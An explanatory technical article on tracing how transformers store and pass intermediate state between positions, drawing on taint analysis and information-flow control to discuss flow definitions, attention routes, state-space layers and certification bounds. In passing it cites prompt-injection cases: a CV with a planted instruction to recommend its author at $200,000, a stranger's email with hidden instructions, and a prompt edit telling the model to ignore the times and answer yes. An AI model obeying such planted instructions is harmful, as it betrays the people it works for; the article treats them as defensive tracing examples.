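# Tracing where a transformer stores and retrieves intermediate state across positions

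## How a transformer moves information between positions, and how taint analysis follows data in a program

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It takes in a text, predicts the next small piece, adds that piece to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Along the way it computes intermediate results that neither the question nor the answer spells out. These results exist only as lists of numbers, which the model computes at one place in the text and uses at another. Tracing this hidden state means finding where the model computed a value, where it stored it and which later steps read it. People who oversee a model by reading its output have reason to want such traces, because some of what decides an answer never appears in that output.

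Computer security researchers have worked on a related problem since the 1970s. A program takes in outside data, copies and recombines it many times, and then produces output, and its owner wants to know whether a secret or a hostile input affected that output. Taint analysis labels the incoming data and passes the label on to whatever the program computes from it. Information-flow control adds rules about where labelled data may go. Both work well when you can tell from a program's code which data each step uses.

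### Inside a transformer

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each. A token's place in the sequence is its position. Each position has a column of vectors, one per layer. A layer is one round of computation with its own learned weights. Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

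*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the column as a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, an attention block adds an update to the vector, and then a feed-forward block does the same. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into next-token probabilities, which are positive and sum to one.

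Attention lets a position take in something from other positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the normalized stream at every position by three learned matrices. The products are a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the position is looking for, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what a reader will receive from it. For a reading position $t$ and an earlier position $i$, the head computes

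$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of a key, $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted sum of values back to the size of the residual stream. Take a head at the third position whose scaled scores for positions one, two and three are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the weights 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If the values were the single numbers 10, 1 and 4, the weighted sum would be about 8.4, mostly the first value with a little of the others mixed in. No finite score gives a weight of exactly zero, so the head takes at least a trace from every position it may read.

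The limit $j \le t$ in the sum is the causal mask. It hides later tokens from earlier positions, so information can travel only forward through the text. Information also travels only upward through the layers. A head in layer 10 reads what the streams held after layer 9, so later positions can read a value first computed in layer 20 only from layer 21 onward.

The rest of the layer never looks sideways. Written out for one position, a layer does the following:

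$$u_t = h_t + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_t, \qquad h_t^{\text{next}} = u_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(u_t))$$

Norm rescales a single vector by the spread of its own entries. The MLP, another name for the feed-forward block, multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Every term here belongs to position $t$ except $o_t$, through which the attention heads bring in information from other positions. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that attention is the only operation in such a model that carries information from one position to another, and they base their whole method for tracing data through model calls on this conclusion. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which pass a running summary along the sequence. Generated text also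 carries information between positions, since each token the model writes becomes input for everything after it.

The same mask prevents later tokens from changing the vectors at an earlier position, so that position's keys and values stay valid as long as the text up to it is unchanged. The software that runs the model can therefore store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. For each new token, the model computes one new column, and in every layer it compares the new queries with the stored keys and takes a weighted sum of the stored values. In Llama 2 7B, each position adds 262,144 numbers to the cache (32 layers, 32 heads, a key and a value of 128 numbers each). The software can discard the residual streams of earlier positions because later positions don't read them directly. Later positions get information about earlier ones only from the cache and the visible tokens.

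The cache may hold intermediate state, which is any value that the model computes at some position and may use later, whether or not the text shows it. For example, a prompt might read, "Anna's train leaves at 9:40 and takes two and a half hours. The station café closes at noon. Will it be open when she arrives? Answer yes or no." The right answer is "No", since she arrives at 12:10. That time appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model has to represent it, or a cruder fact such as "after noon", before it can compare her arrival with the closing time.

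Where the model computes it is an open question. No position before the journey time can hold 12:10, because the causal mask prevents earlier positions from attending to the journey time. From there on, several possible computations fit the text equally well, and all of them produce the answer "No". The model might add the times at the end of the first sentence, leave the result in the cache and read it at the last position. It might compare the arrival with closing time as soon as it reaches "noon", before the question appears. Or the last position might fetch 9:40 and the journey time separately and add them in its middle layers.

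### Labels in a program

The café problem is easy to write as a program, with times in minutes after midnight:

```
1  departure := get_input()
2  arrival := departure + 150
3  fare := 30
4  open := 1
5  if arrival > 720 then open := 0
6  print(open)
```

Line 1 is the source, where the data of interest enters, and line 6 is the sink, where it would matter if that data arrived. In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley split a taint policy into rules for introducing, propagating and checking taint. Here the introduction rule taints whatever `get_input` returns. The usual propagation rule taints the result of an operation if either operand is tainted, so `departure` taints `arrival`, while `fare` stays clean because it comes from a constant. The check at line 6 tests whether `open` is tainted.

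It does not under the propagation rule alone, because line 5 assigns the constant 0, and a constant is clean. But anyone who sees the output learns whether Anna arrives after noon.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, named the two cases explicit and implicit flow. In an explicit flow, a statement transfers data directly, as line 2 does. In an implicit flow, a condition influences data by deciding whether a statement runs. An obvious fix is a branch rule, which adds the condition's label to anything the program assigns inside a branch. The table gives the results for two runs, one with the 9:40 train and one with a 9:20 train.

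| Variable | Value, 9:40 run | Value, 9:20 run | Label by the data rule | Label with the branch rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `departure` | 580 | 560 | tainted | tainted |
| `arrival` | 730 | 710 | tainted | tainted |
| `fare` | 30 | 30 | clean | clean |
| `open` | 0 | 1 | clean in both runs | tainted at 9:40, clean at 9:20 |

The last cell shows a flow of information that the branch rule misses. In the 9:20 run, the program skips the assignment, so the rule has nothing to act on and `open` reaches the sink untainted. Its value still reveals that the train gets in by noon, because it shows that the assignment did not run.

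Denning reproduces a small program by J. S. Fenton that exploits this gap to leak a secret value, `a`. The program starts with two clean variables, `b` and `c`, both false. If `a` is false, it sets `c` to true. Then, if `c` is still false, it sets `b` to true. When `a` is true, the program skips the first assignment, so `c` stays false and clean, and the second test sets `b` to true. That test reads only a clean variable, so `b` stays clean. When `a` is false, `c` becomes true and tainted, so the program skips the second assignment and `b` keeps its initial false value and clean label. In both cases, `b` ends up equal to `a` but untainted.

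A taint analysis can thus err in two ways. Schwartz and colleagues call it undertainting when the analysis misses a real flow and overtainting when it marks a value that does not derive from the source, and they call an analysis precise if it does neither. Table lookups show the trade-off. If a program uses a tainted input as an index into a table and the analysis leaves the fetched entry unmarked, an attacker can control which entry is fetched without being detected. But marking the entry causes problems for programs like tcpdump, a network tool that uses the first byte of each packet to pick a printing routine from a table. Schwartz and colleagues note that this policy would raise an error on every non-trivial run of tcpdump. Table lookups are relevant to transformers because an attention head is something like a lookup whose address the model computes from its own data.

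Yan and Yin surveyed a number of existing taint systems, whose designers had mostly written the rules by hand. They found that every system was unsound (it could miss flows) or imprecise, and that many were very imprecise.

### One run or all runs

In the 9:20 run, the café program leaks through a line that never executes, so watching that run, however carefully, cannot reveal the leak. This is the basic limit of dynamic analysis, which follows one execution as it happens. Static analysis works from the program's text and covers every execution the text allows. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) makes the general point that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible executions, so a single execution cannot establish whether it holds.

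A compiler can determine that line 5 might assign `open`, whatever the input. In Denning's remedy for Fenton's program, the compiler finds the variables that a branch could change and inserts an instruction that raises their labels when the branch ends, whether or not the program took that branch. As a result, `open` carries the label in both runs. The certification procedure in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, which Dorothy and Peter Denning published in 1977, does all its checking before the program runs. It can prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input.

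Static analysis achieves its guarantee by treating flows that might happen as flows that do, which causes another kind of overtainting. Suppose line 5 set `open` to 0 in both branches, making the output constant. If `departure` were secret and `open` public, the typing rules that Sabelfeld and Myers set out would still reject the program, because they forbid any assignment to a public variable under a secret condition, even when both branches assign the same value.

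A run-time monitor can also close the gap without a compiler's help. Denning reports a method that Fenton and others proposed: if a variable's label rose inside a branch, the monitor restores the label and value the variable had before the branch. This stops the leak but also discards the branch's results, so the café program would print 1 for every train. A blunter method keeps the results but treats everything the program computes after testing a secret as secret, so labels rise and never fall. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and they consider it the reason purely dynamic labelling proved too restrictive for general use. A trace with label creep is safe but close to useless, because it ends up showing that everything depends on everything.

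Some taint labels can be removed. A common instruction on Intel-type processors combines a register with itself by exclusive-or, which always gives zero, and some taint tools recognize this pattern and clear the label. Overwriting a variable with a constant also clears its label in straight-line code. Knowing when to remove a label is harder than adding one. Schwartz and colleagues call the removal of taint that is no longer warranted sanitization, and they describe knowing when to do it as a significant challenge.

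### What labels may mean, and when a flow is allowed

So far the label has been a single bit, but Denning's lattice model allows a finite set of security classes. It also has a relation $A \to B$, which means that information in class $A$ may flow into class $B$, and an operator $\oplus$ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. Denning argues that, for consistency, if data may go from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, it must also be allowed to go from $A$ to $C$. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on that flow by going through $B$. The combined class $A \oplus B$ must also be the lowest class that both $A$ and $B$ may flow into. The result is a lattice, a partial order in which any two elements have a least upper bound, or join.

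Two classes, confidential and unconfidential, are enough to form a lattice, and the military levels from unclassified to top secret form a longer chain. A lattice of sets is more useful for tracing. In Denning's example, each class is a set drawn from medical, financial and criminal records, the join is the union, and data may flow only into a place whose set includes the data's own set. If the sets contain sources instead of kinds of record, each label lists the data's origins. If the journey time were also an input, `arrival` would carry {departure, journey time}, and a person judging a trace could see which inputs `arrival` came from.

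A label describes the steps of a computation. What its owner usually cares about is the outcome, and for that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the standard definition. They picture a machine that takes commands from several users and shows output to each. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands, and let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from the group $G$ struck out. The group $G$ does not interfere with a group $G'$ if, for every $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

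$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u$$

where $[\![w]\!]_u$ is what $u$ sees after $w$. One of their examples concerns the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If these do not interfere with a user and the file did not exist at the start, the system will tell that user forever that there is no such file, whatever others have done.

Work on programming languages restated the idea in terms of inputs. In Sabelfeld and Myers's version, a program satisfies noninterference if any two starting states that differ only in their secret part lead to results that an observer cannot tell apart. In the café prompt, moving the departure from 9:40 to 9:50 leaves the answer at "No", and a tester who stopped there might conclude that the departure time had no influence. Moving it to 9:20 changes the answer. A single pair of runs that disagree is enough to refute noninterference, but testing can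 establish it only by covering every possible input.

Goguen and Meseguer also saw their definition as a correction to flow analysis, which they said first lists everything that could influence something else, then chains the entries together, and ends up with many cases that cannot occur. Their relation does not assume that influence is transitive. Suppose a source affects only the first half of a record and a later step reads only the second half. The source influences the record and the record influences the later step, but the source does not influence the later step. Label propagation at the level of whole records would report a flow from the source to that step.

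Few useful systems fully satisfy noninterference, and they aren't meant to. Even when it refuses a login, a password checker has to reveal that the guess was not the password. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives this example and that of a statistical office that publishes an average salary. Declassification is the deliberate release of information that the labels would otherwise block.

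In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997), each label lists the data's owners and, for each owner, the readers that owner permits. Data derived from several owners keeps all their restrictions, so only readers whom every owner permits may see it. Each owner can relax only its own part of the label. In the paper's medical example, a patient's history passes to researchers through a trusted program that removes names and acts with the patient's authority. The researchers then give the records to a statistics package, which may compute with them but cannot release them because the package's makers do not own the records.

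A rule that permits a release may not limit how much information goes out with it. Sabelfeld and Sands sort policies by what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. They warn that controlling only one of these is not enough. For example, a rule that lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker could ask for different ones with each purchase until they had the whole number. A policy about what to release can use the same two-run test as noninterference. Suppose Anna is willing to reveal only whether she arrives after noon. Then any two departure times that put her arrival on the same side of noon must give the same output. The six-line program passes this test, but a version that printed `arrival` would fail.

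### Dense vectors in place of named variables

Developers already use this machinery around language models. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built FIDES, a controller for AI agents, which are models that can call tools such as an email client. FIDES labels every message and tool result for confidentiality and integrity, joins the labels using Denning's method, and blocks a consequential action when the labels behind it violate a policy. For example, an email from a stranger that contains hidden instructions makes the context untrusted, and the agent then cannot send mail to an outside address. Costa and colleagues formally model the language model as a single function that maps labeled messages to a labeled output.

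Label creep sets in when a single function takes many inputs. For a model call, the cautious choice is to give the output the labels of everything in the prompt. Xu and colleagues examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12 to 14% of the values that programs had inserted into their prompts did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, could not use them or refused the request. The cautious choice would still give the output those values' labels. A more precise analysis has to look inside the function, where most of what software analysis methods rely on is unavailable.

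In the six-line program, most pairs of variables are unrelated, and this is visible in the code. For example, the definition of `fare` does not mention `departure`. A transformer has no such missing connections between a position and the ones before it, because every attention weight is positive in principle. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head computes about half a million of these weights, and the 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B together compute more than 500 million. A rule that passed a label along with every read would therefore label every position after the source by the end of the first layer.

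The vectors also don't divide into named slots that could carry separate labels. Ferrando and colleagues explain why using a network of two consecutive matrices. If the numbers between them are rotated and the second matrix undoes the rotation, the output doesn't change, so no single coordinate in the middle needs to mean anything by itself. Neurons in the feed-forward block are more likely to have individual meanings, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such constraint, and 12:10 may be spread across hundreds of its coordinates, together with whatever else the position holds. A program can remove taint by overwriting a value, but each transformer block only adds to the stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, but detecting this requires looking at the numbers, because the sequence of operations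 is the same either way.

A transformer is easier to trace than a program in one respect. Except in designs that choose among several feed-forward blocks at each position, it performs the same operations on every input of a given length. It has no branch that a run might skip, so Fenton's trick with the unexecuted statement has no literal counterpart. The input instead affects the attention weights and the outputs of the nonlinear functions, so a different departure time can change both which positions a head reads and what it copies from them. One recorded run therefore shows every operation, but the attention weights for only one input. The operations alone allow almost anything after the source to depend on it. To narrow this down, a method has to decide which reads with small attention weights carried nothing that mattered, and each such decision could miss a true flow.

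## Choosing the source, the sink and the meaning of flow, and listing the possible routes

Before measuring anything, a person tracing the café prompt has to decide what to trace. They might ask whether the departure time affected the answer, or whether the last position read an arrival time from the cache. One can be true and the other false in the same run. They also have to decide what "affected" means. They can then use the architecture and the weights to rule out some routes without running the model.

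### Where a trace starts and ends

The simplest source is a span of the prompt. Xu and colleagues use the spans that a program fills in at run time, such as a user's query or a retrieved document. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) allows any contiguous group of tokens as a source. In its running example, an AI agent screens job applicants, and one applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend that applicant at a salary of $200,000. The employer's hiring criteria and the planted instruction both come before the recommendation, so a useful trace has to treat them as separate sources.

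The tracer knows what a prompt span contains and can edit it and rerun the model. But a trace from the span to the answer doesn't show what happens in between. Finding that "9:40" affected "No" doesn't tell the tracer whether the model computed 12:10 at the end of the first sentence or only at the last position.

For that, the source has to be inside the model, such as a position's entry in the KV cache. If changing the entry at the end of the first sentence changes the answer, later positions used something in it. The trace still can't show where the contents came from. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) distinguishes the position where information originates from the cached states that later represent its influence. The entry could hold 12:10, a copy of 9:40, or both, and a trace that treats it as one unit cannot separate them.

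A narrower source is a direction in the residual stream, a fixed vector whose dot product with the stream gives a single number. If researchers have found a direction whose number rises with the arrival time, they can trace that number alone and ignore whatever else the position holds. This can produce a false negative, because the model may also store the arrival time in a form that the direction does not capture.

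A direction can also serve as a sink. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, measures a head's output along one chosen vector. If the vector is the difference between the rows for "No" and "Yes" in the matrix that produces the token scores, the result is the head's direct contribution to the gap between the two answers' scores (with the scale of the final normalization held fixed). A head that scores zero can still affect the answer indirectly, through later layers that transform its output.

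More often the sink is an output token. The model scores each token at the position just before it, so the sink for "No" is the last position of the prompt. For longer outputs, Xu and colleagues use every position that predicts an output token. They feed the recorded prompt and answer back through the model, so that each position receives the same context as in the original run. Because this fixes the answer's text, using only one token as the sink can be misleading. Suppose the model had answered, "She arrives at 12:10, so no." With that text fixed, the final "no" may barely depend on the departure time, because the model can read 12:10 from its own answer. The departure time influenced the model's earlier choice of "12:10", and a trace shows that influence only if the earlier tokens are also sinks.

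Štorek and colleagues list tool arguments, memory updates and messages to other agents among their possible sinks, all of which consist of tokens. In a tool call that sends an email, the address and the body can depend on different sources, so a single verdict on the whole call may hide the part that matters for security.

The sink can also be another position inside the model. A trace to that position can show that a value arrived there, even if the model never used it afterwards. Using the output as the sink misses anything that the model stored during this answer and will use only in the next one.

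### Four meanings of flow

In a transformer, noninterference requires that no replacement of the source span, in any prompt, changes the sink. Štorek and colleagues consider this too strong a target for AI agents, since any token may weakly affect any later one. The requirement is even stronger because it covers every possible replacement. For example, someone could replace Anna's name with an instruction to ignore the times and answer yes, and the model might well obey. Her name would then count as interfering with the answer, even though it had no bearing on the answer in the original run.

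Reach describes only what happened in one recorded run. A span reaches the output if its content appears there, copied or reworked, or if it determined something about the output, such as a decision, a calculated result or the format. Xu and colleagues took this definition from earlier work on labelling model calls. To apply it, they had three language models read each prompt and output, discuss the labels for up to three rounds, and then vote. Before discussion, the models' labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

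Local flow concerns very small changes to one recorded input. Štorek and colleagues add random noise to the source's embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for the source's tokens. They define flow as the mutual information between the noise and the next token, which is how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the noise. Flow is zero exactly when the token is independent of the noise. Nobody has to judge the output to measure flow this way, but the noise is much smaller than a change of word.

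The last meaning of flow is the causal effect of the source on the sink, measured by comparing two chosen inputs. The tracer picks a replacement for the source, runs the model with the original and with the replacement, and compares the results at the sink. The measured effect holds only for that pair of inputs.

These definitions can give conflicting results for the same answer. Xu and colleagues prove this with a small two-token model. It fits the café prompt if $u$ is Anna's arrival time in tens of minutes after noon, "No" has the score $20u$ and "Yes" has the score 0. The 9:40 train gives $u = 1$, and softmax gives "Yes" a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The 9:50 train gives $u = 2$ and makes "Yes" even less likely. The 9:20 train gives $u = -1$, which swaps the probabilities from the 9:40 case, so the model answers "Yes" with near certainty.

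| Meaning of flow | Does the departure time flow to "No" in the 9:40 run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Yes | Some other departure time changes the answer |
| Reach | Yes | The time determines the decision |
| Local flow | Almost none | The log-probability of "No" has a slope of only $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ in $u$ |
| Causal effect, compared with 9:50 | None | The answer is "No" both times |
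| Causal effect, compared with 9:20 | Yes | The answer becomes "Yes" |

The conclusion for 9:50 also depends on what we record at the sink. If we record the full set of probabilities and not just the chosen token, the two runs differ slightly, and under a strict reading that difference would count as flow.

Answers this certain are common. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave more than 99% probability to about one in five of its outputs. They took 906 pairs of a prompt span and one of these outputs, and reran the model with several replacements for each span. For 84 spans, one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it, so a tracer who tried only the first would have missed that these spans reached the output.

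The right definition of flow depends on what the trace is for. Guaranteeing that a secret cannot leak requires noninterference, or some bounded version of it. A causal comparison is enough to find out whether an earlier train would have changed the answer. Xu and colleagues argue that labels should be passed along according to reach, because a decision derived from labelled data should carry the label even when the model was certain. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary programs, but less so for overseers who worry about concealed influence, because reach counts only what shows in the output. Labelling by reach would probably miss a source that tilted the model towards one of two synonyms.

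### Which positions a source can affect

Once the source is chosen, the architecture determines which vectors could depend on it. Under full causal attention, a change to a prompt token can affect every layer of its own column and of every later column. A source inside the model can affect fewer vectors. For example, in a 1,000-token prompt to Llama 2 7B, a value that first appears in the output of layer 20 at position 600 can affect only the 12 remaining layers of its own column and of the 400 later columns. Those are 4,812 of the 32,000 layer outputs, or about 15%.

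That 15% includes the final vector of every later position, so a yes-or-no label still marks all the remaining text. Štorek and colleagues call this taint explosion.

Listing routes instead of labelling positions also leaves many possibilities. A direct route needs one attention read, which any of the 1,024 heads could perform. A relay with one stop needs two heads in different layers and a position between the source and the sink. If the source and sink are ten positions apart, there are 496 ways to choose the two layers, 1,024 ways to choose one head from each, and nine positions for the stop. This gives about 4.6 million one-stop routes, and relays with more stops add to that total.

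The picture changes when a model limits how far back its heads can look. In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to the latest $W$ positions, including itself, and the weights outside that window are exactly zero. Information can therefore travel at most $W-1$ positions in one layer. The next layer can carry it another $W-1$ positions, because the vectors it reads may already contain something from further back. DeLise and Cromelin write $R_l$ for the greatest distance after $l$ layers. Before any attention, a vector depends only on its own token, which gives

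$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_{l+1} = R_l + (W-1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_L = L(W-1).$$

With 32 layers and a window of 512, information can travel at most $32 \times 511 = 16{,}352$ positions. A source at position 1,000 cannot affect any vector beyond position 17,352 unless the model generates text that depends on it, which starts a new chain.

By the same arithmetic, information needs at least ten reads to travel 5,000 positions, since nine reads cover at most 4,599. It must therefore stop at nine or more positions on the way, and it cannot arrive before the tenth layer, so a tracer can skip the first nine layers at the sink. At the maximum distance, only one chain of positions is possible, with a full-length jump in every layer.

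DeLise and Cromelin stress that the formula describes possible dependence and does not guarantee that anything useful travels that far. To cross 16,352 positions, a value would have to be relayed through 31 stops, with a head picking it up and passing it on at each one. Their experiments on whether models do this belong to a later stage of tracing, after the source has left the cache.

Many newer models mix windowed and full-attention layers. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, repeats a block of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention. Information can move at most $3 \times 2{,}047 = 6{,}141$ positions through the first three layers, but the fourth can carry it to any later position. A single full-attention layer therefore removes the model's overall distance limit, although the windowed layers still restrict which routes exist.

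### Extra routes through state-space layers

Hybrid models need a longer list, because their state-space layers also carry information forward, in a running state that they update at each position. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, write the update for one channel of a common type, which includes the Mamba design, as

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is what the layer adds at position $t$, and $a_t$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much of the old state survives. In Mamba, the layer computes both from the input at that position and shortly before it.

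A source can influence later positions through its write $u_t$ or its decay $a_t$. The write is comparable to a value that an attention head copies, but the decay has no such counterpart, because it can change what later positions read without contributing any content. Suppose the state holds 10 when the layer comes to a full stop, and the full stop sets $a_t$ to 0.05 and writes nothing. The state drops to 0.5, and every later position that reads it gets a twentieth of what it would have received.

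Xu and colleagues prove that this effect does not depend on the extent to which later positions read the source, and they compare it to an implicit flow through a branch in a program. Someone who traced only the writes would conclude that the full stop had no effect.

Mamba layers add a third route through a small convolution, which mixes each position's input with those of the three previous positions before the state update. None of these routes appears in a list of attention reads. In Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, 4 of the 42 layers use attention and 21 are state-space layers, so a list of attention routes would leave out most of the layers that move information between positions.

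### What the weights show about pairs of heads

The architecture permits any head to pass information to any head in a later layer. The learned weights show which pairs are better suited to it. Ferrando and colleagues explain the calculation, which comes from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. For each head, multiply the matrix that makes values by the matrix that writes the head's output back into the stream. The product, $W_{OV}$, describes what the head does to a vector that it copies from one position to another. If two heads act in sequence, the product of their matrices describes the combined copy, and

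$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert W^{1}_{OV} W^{2}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{1}_{OV} \rVert_F \, \lVert W^{2}_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

measures how well they fit together. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For example, suppose the stream has only two coordinates, and the earlier head reads the first and writes its output to the second. The score is 1 if the later head reads only the second coordinate, and 0 if it reads only the first, because the product is then all zeros.

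Real heads seldom give such clear results. Two randomly oriented matrices in a 4,096-dimensional space typically score about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so only scores well above that are meaningful. Llama 2 7B has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and a researcher can score them all from the weights alone.

Ferrando and colleagues call this case V-composition, because the later head copies what the earlier one wrote. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries or keys and so affects which positions that head attends to. This resembles implicit flow, and a tracer who scored only V-composition would miss it. In the café prompt, for instance, one head might mark the position that holds a time, and a later head might use the mark to find that position.

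Routes with high scores are worth checking first, but a low score does not rule a route out. A feed-forward block between the two heads may convert the earlier head's output into a form that the later head reads. The score also averages over all directions, so it can be low even when the pair transmits well along the direction that carries the relevant value.

### Proving that a change has no effect

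Another static method, abstract interpretation, can prove that certain changes do not affect the output. It runs the model on a set of inputs at once, represented in the simplest version by an interval for each number. If a query entry lies between 1 and 2 and a key entry between −1 and 1, their product lies between −2 and 2. The analysis does this for every operation, always rounding outward, so the final set contains every output the model could produce from those inputs. If "No" scores higher than "Yes" throughout that set, every input in the starting set gives the same answer. The proof, or certificate, amounts to noninterference for a limited range of inputs.

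The outward rounding can cause a numerical form of overtainting, so the result is unclear if "Yes" wins somewhere in the final set. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that the rounding may have added outputs the model can never produce, which leads to false alarms.

The usual cause is that separate intervals don't capture how numbers depend on each other. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three attention weights. The first is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Judged separately, the first two could both be 0.5, so the analysis can't prove that the head attends most to the first position. But attention weights sum to one, and since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the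 second can be at most 0.3. With that constraint, the proof succeeds by a margin of 0.2.

Liu and colleagues improve the bounds on the products between queries and keys. Earlier work bounded each product with a plane that fits closely on one side of the curved surface and loosely on the other. Liu and colleagues combine it with a second plane that fits closely on the opposite side. On 1,400 tasks with ten small models, their method usually gave tighter results than the earlier one.

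Better bounds have limits. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the reading position's query can vary along with the keys. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. The query is fixed in the first layer whenever the source and reading positions differ, because a change at the source has not yet reached the reading position's residual stream. From the second layer on, it may have. Ataei also shows how to compute the exact worst case when the possible changes are a list of replacement tokens, which is closer to what tracing requires. These exact methods apply to single heads, not to a chain of layers.

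Over many layers, the outward rounding adds up. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen model inputs and outputs, concludes that for language the resulting bounds become too loose to be informative. When Zhang and colleagues bounded a four-layer toy model one layer after another, they could certify the top attention target in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and in none in the fourth. A search for counterexamples had found none in 95% of the third-layer cases and 80% of the fourth-layer cases.

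They got further by approximating the whole stack of layers once, as a linear function around the recorded input, with an allowance for the error. As of late 2026, their largest test models appear to be the largest language models with certificates of this kind. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The table shows how often the method succeeded when every coordinate of every token's embedding could change by a given amount.

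| Certified property | Allowed change | Certified | No counterexample found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, top attention target in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, top attention target in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, top attention target in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small, next token after all 12 layers | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
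| GPT-2 small, next token after all 12 layers | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 small, next token after all 12 layers | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Only the first row is a full proof. In the others, Zhang and colleagues estimated the error allowance from sampled inputs and multiplied it by a safety factor. A sampled allowance can still be too small, although they found no counterexample to a certificate in 450 checks of final outputs on GPT-2 small and the smaller BERT-tiny. They also derived an allowance that needs no sampling, but on the toy model it was up to 2,000 times larger than the sampled one, which would make certificates far harder to obtain. The method is also slow, taking about 45 minutes for each GPT-2 medium example.

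The certified changes are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No certificate in the table covers replacing even one word, so none could show whether a 9:20 train would change Anna's answer. Zhang and colleagues certified some properties over a set containing five paraphrases of a sentence, but only for the first layer of BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters.

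Within those limits, a certificate can show that a head's top attention target stays the same under small input changes, which a single run cannot. Earlier research found two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the previous occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts with an allowed change of 0.0005. One head kept its top target in every prompt. They could certify the other in only one prompt, although it had picked the expected position in 36 of the unchanged prompts. A tracer could therefore rely on the first head's route for slightly different inputs, but would have no such assurance for the second.

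State-space layers are easier to bound over long texts. In the update above, suppose $a_t$ always lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and $u_t$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The interval formula that Xie and Alanwar use settles at a range of about 2.3 to 11 for the state. The true range is 4.5 to 11, so the lower bound is loose, but the range does not keep widening as the text gets longer. Xie and Alanwar used this principle to build certificates that hold for contexts of unlimited length, though so far only in small models.

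For models of the size people use, the available guarantees are statistical. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives certificates for Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, but these certificates allow a set share of the altered prompts to fail. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute lower bounds on the probability that a current model responds to a given prompt with harmful output. Both kinds of result describe the model's outputs as a whole, so neither can rule out any of the routes on a tracer's list.

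## Propagating taint through the attention layers

The architecture and weights alone rule out few routes, because how strongly each head attends to each position depends on the prompt. A recorded forward pass contains every attention weight, query, key and value for a given prompt, so a tracer can use it to propagate a label layer by layer, much as dynamic taint analysis propagates one through a single execution of a program. The label has to be a number, because a yes-or-no label would still mark everything after the source.

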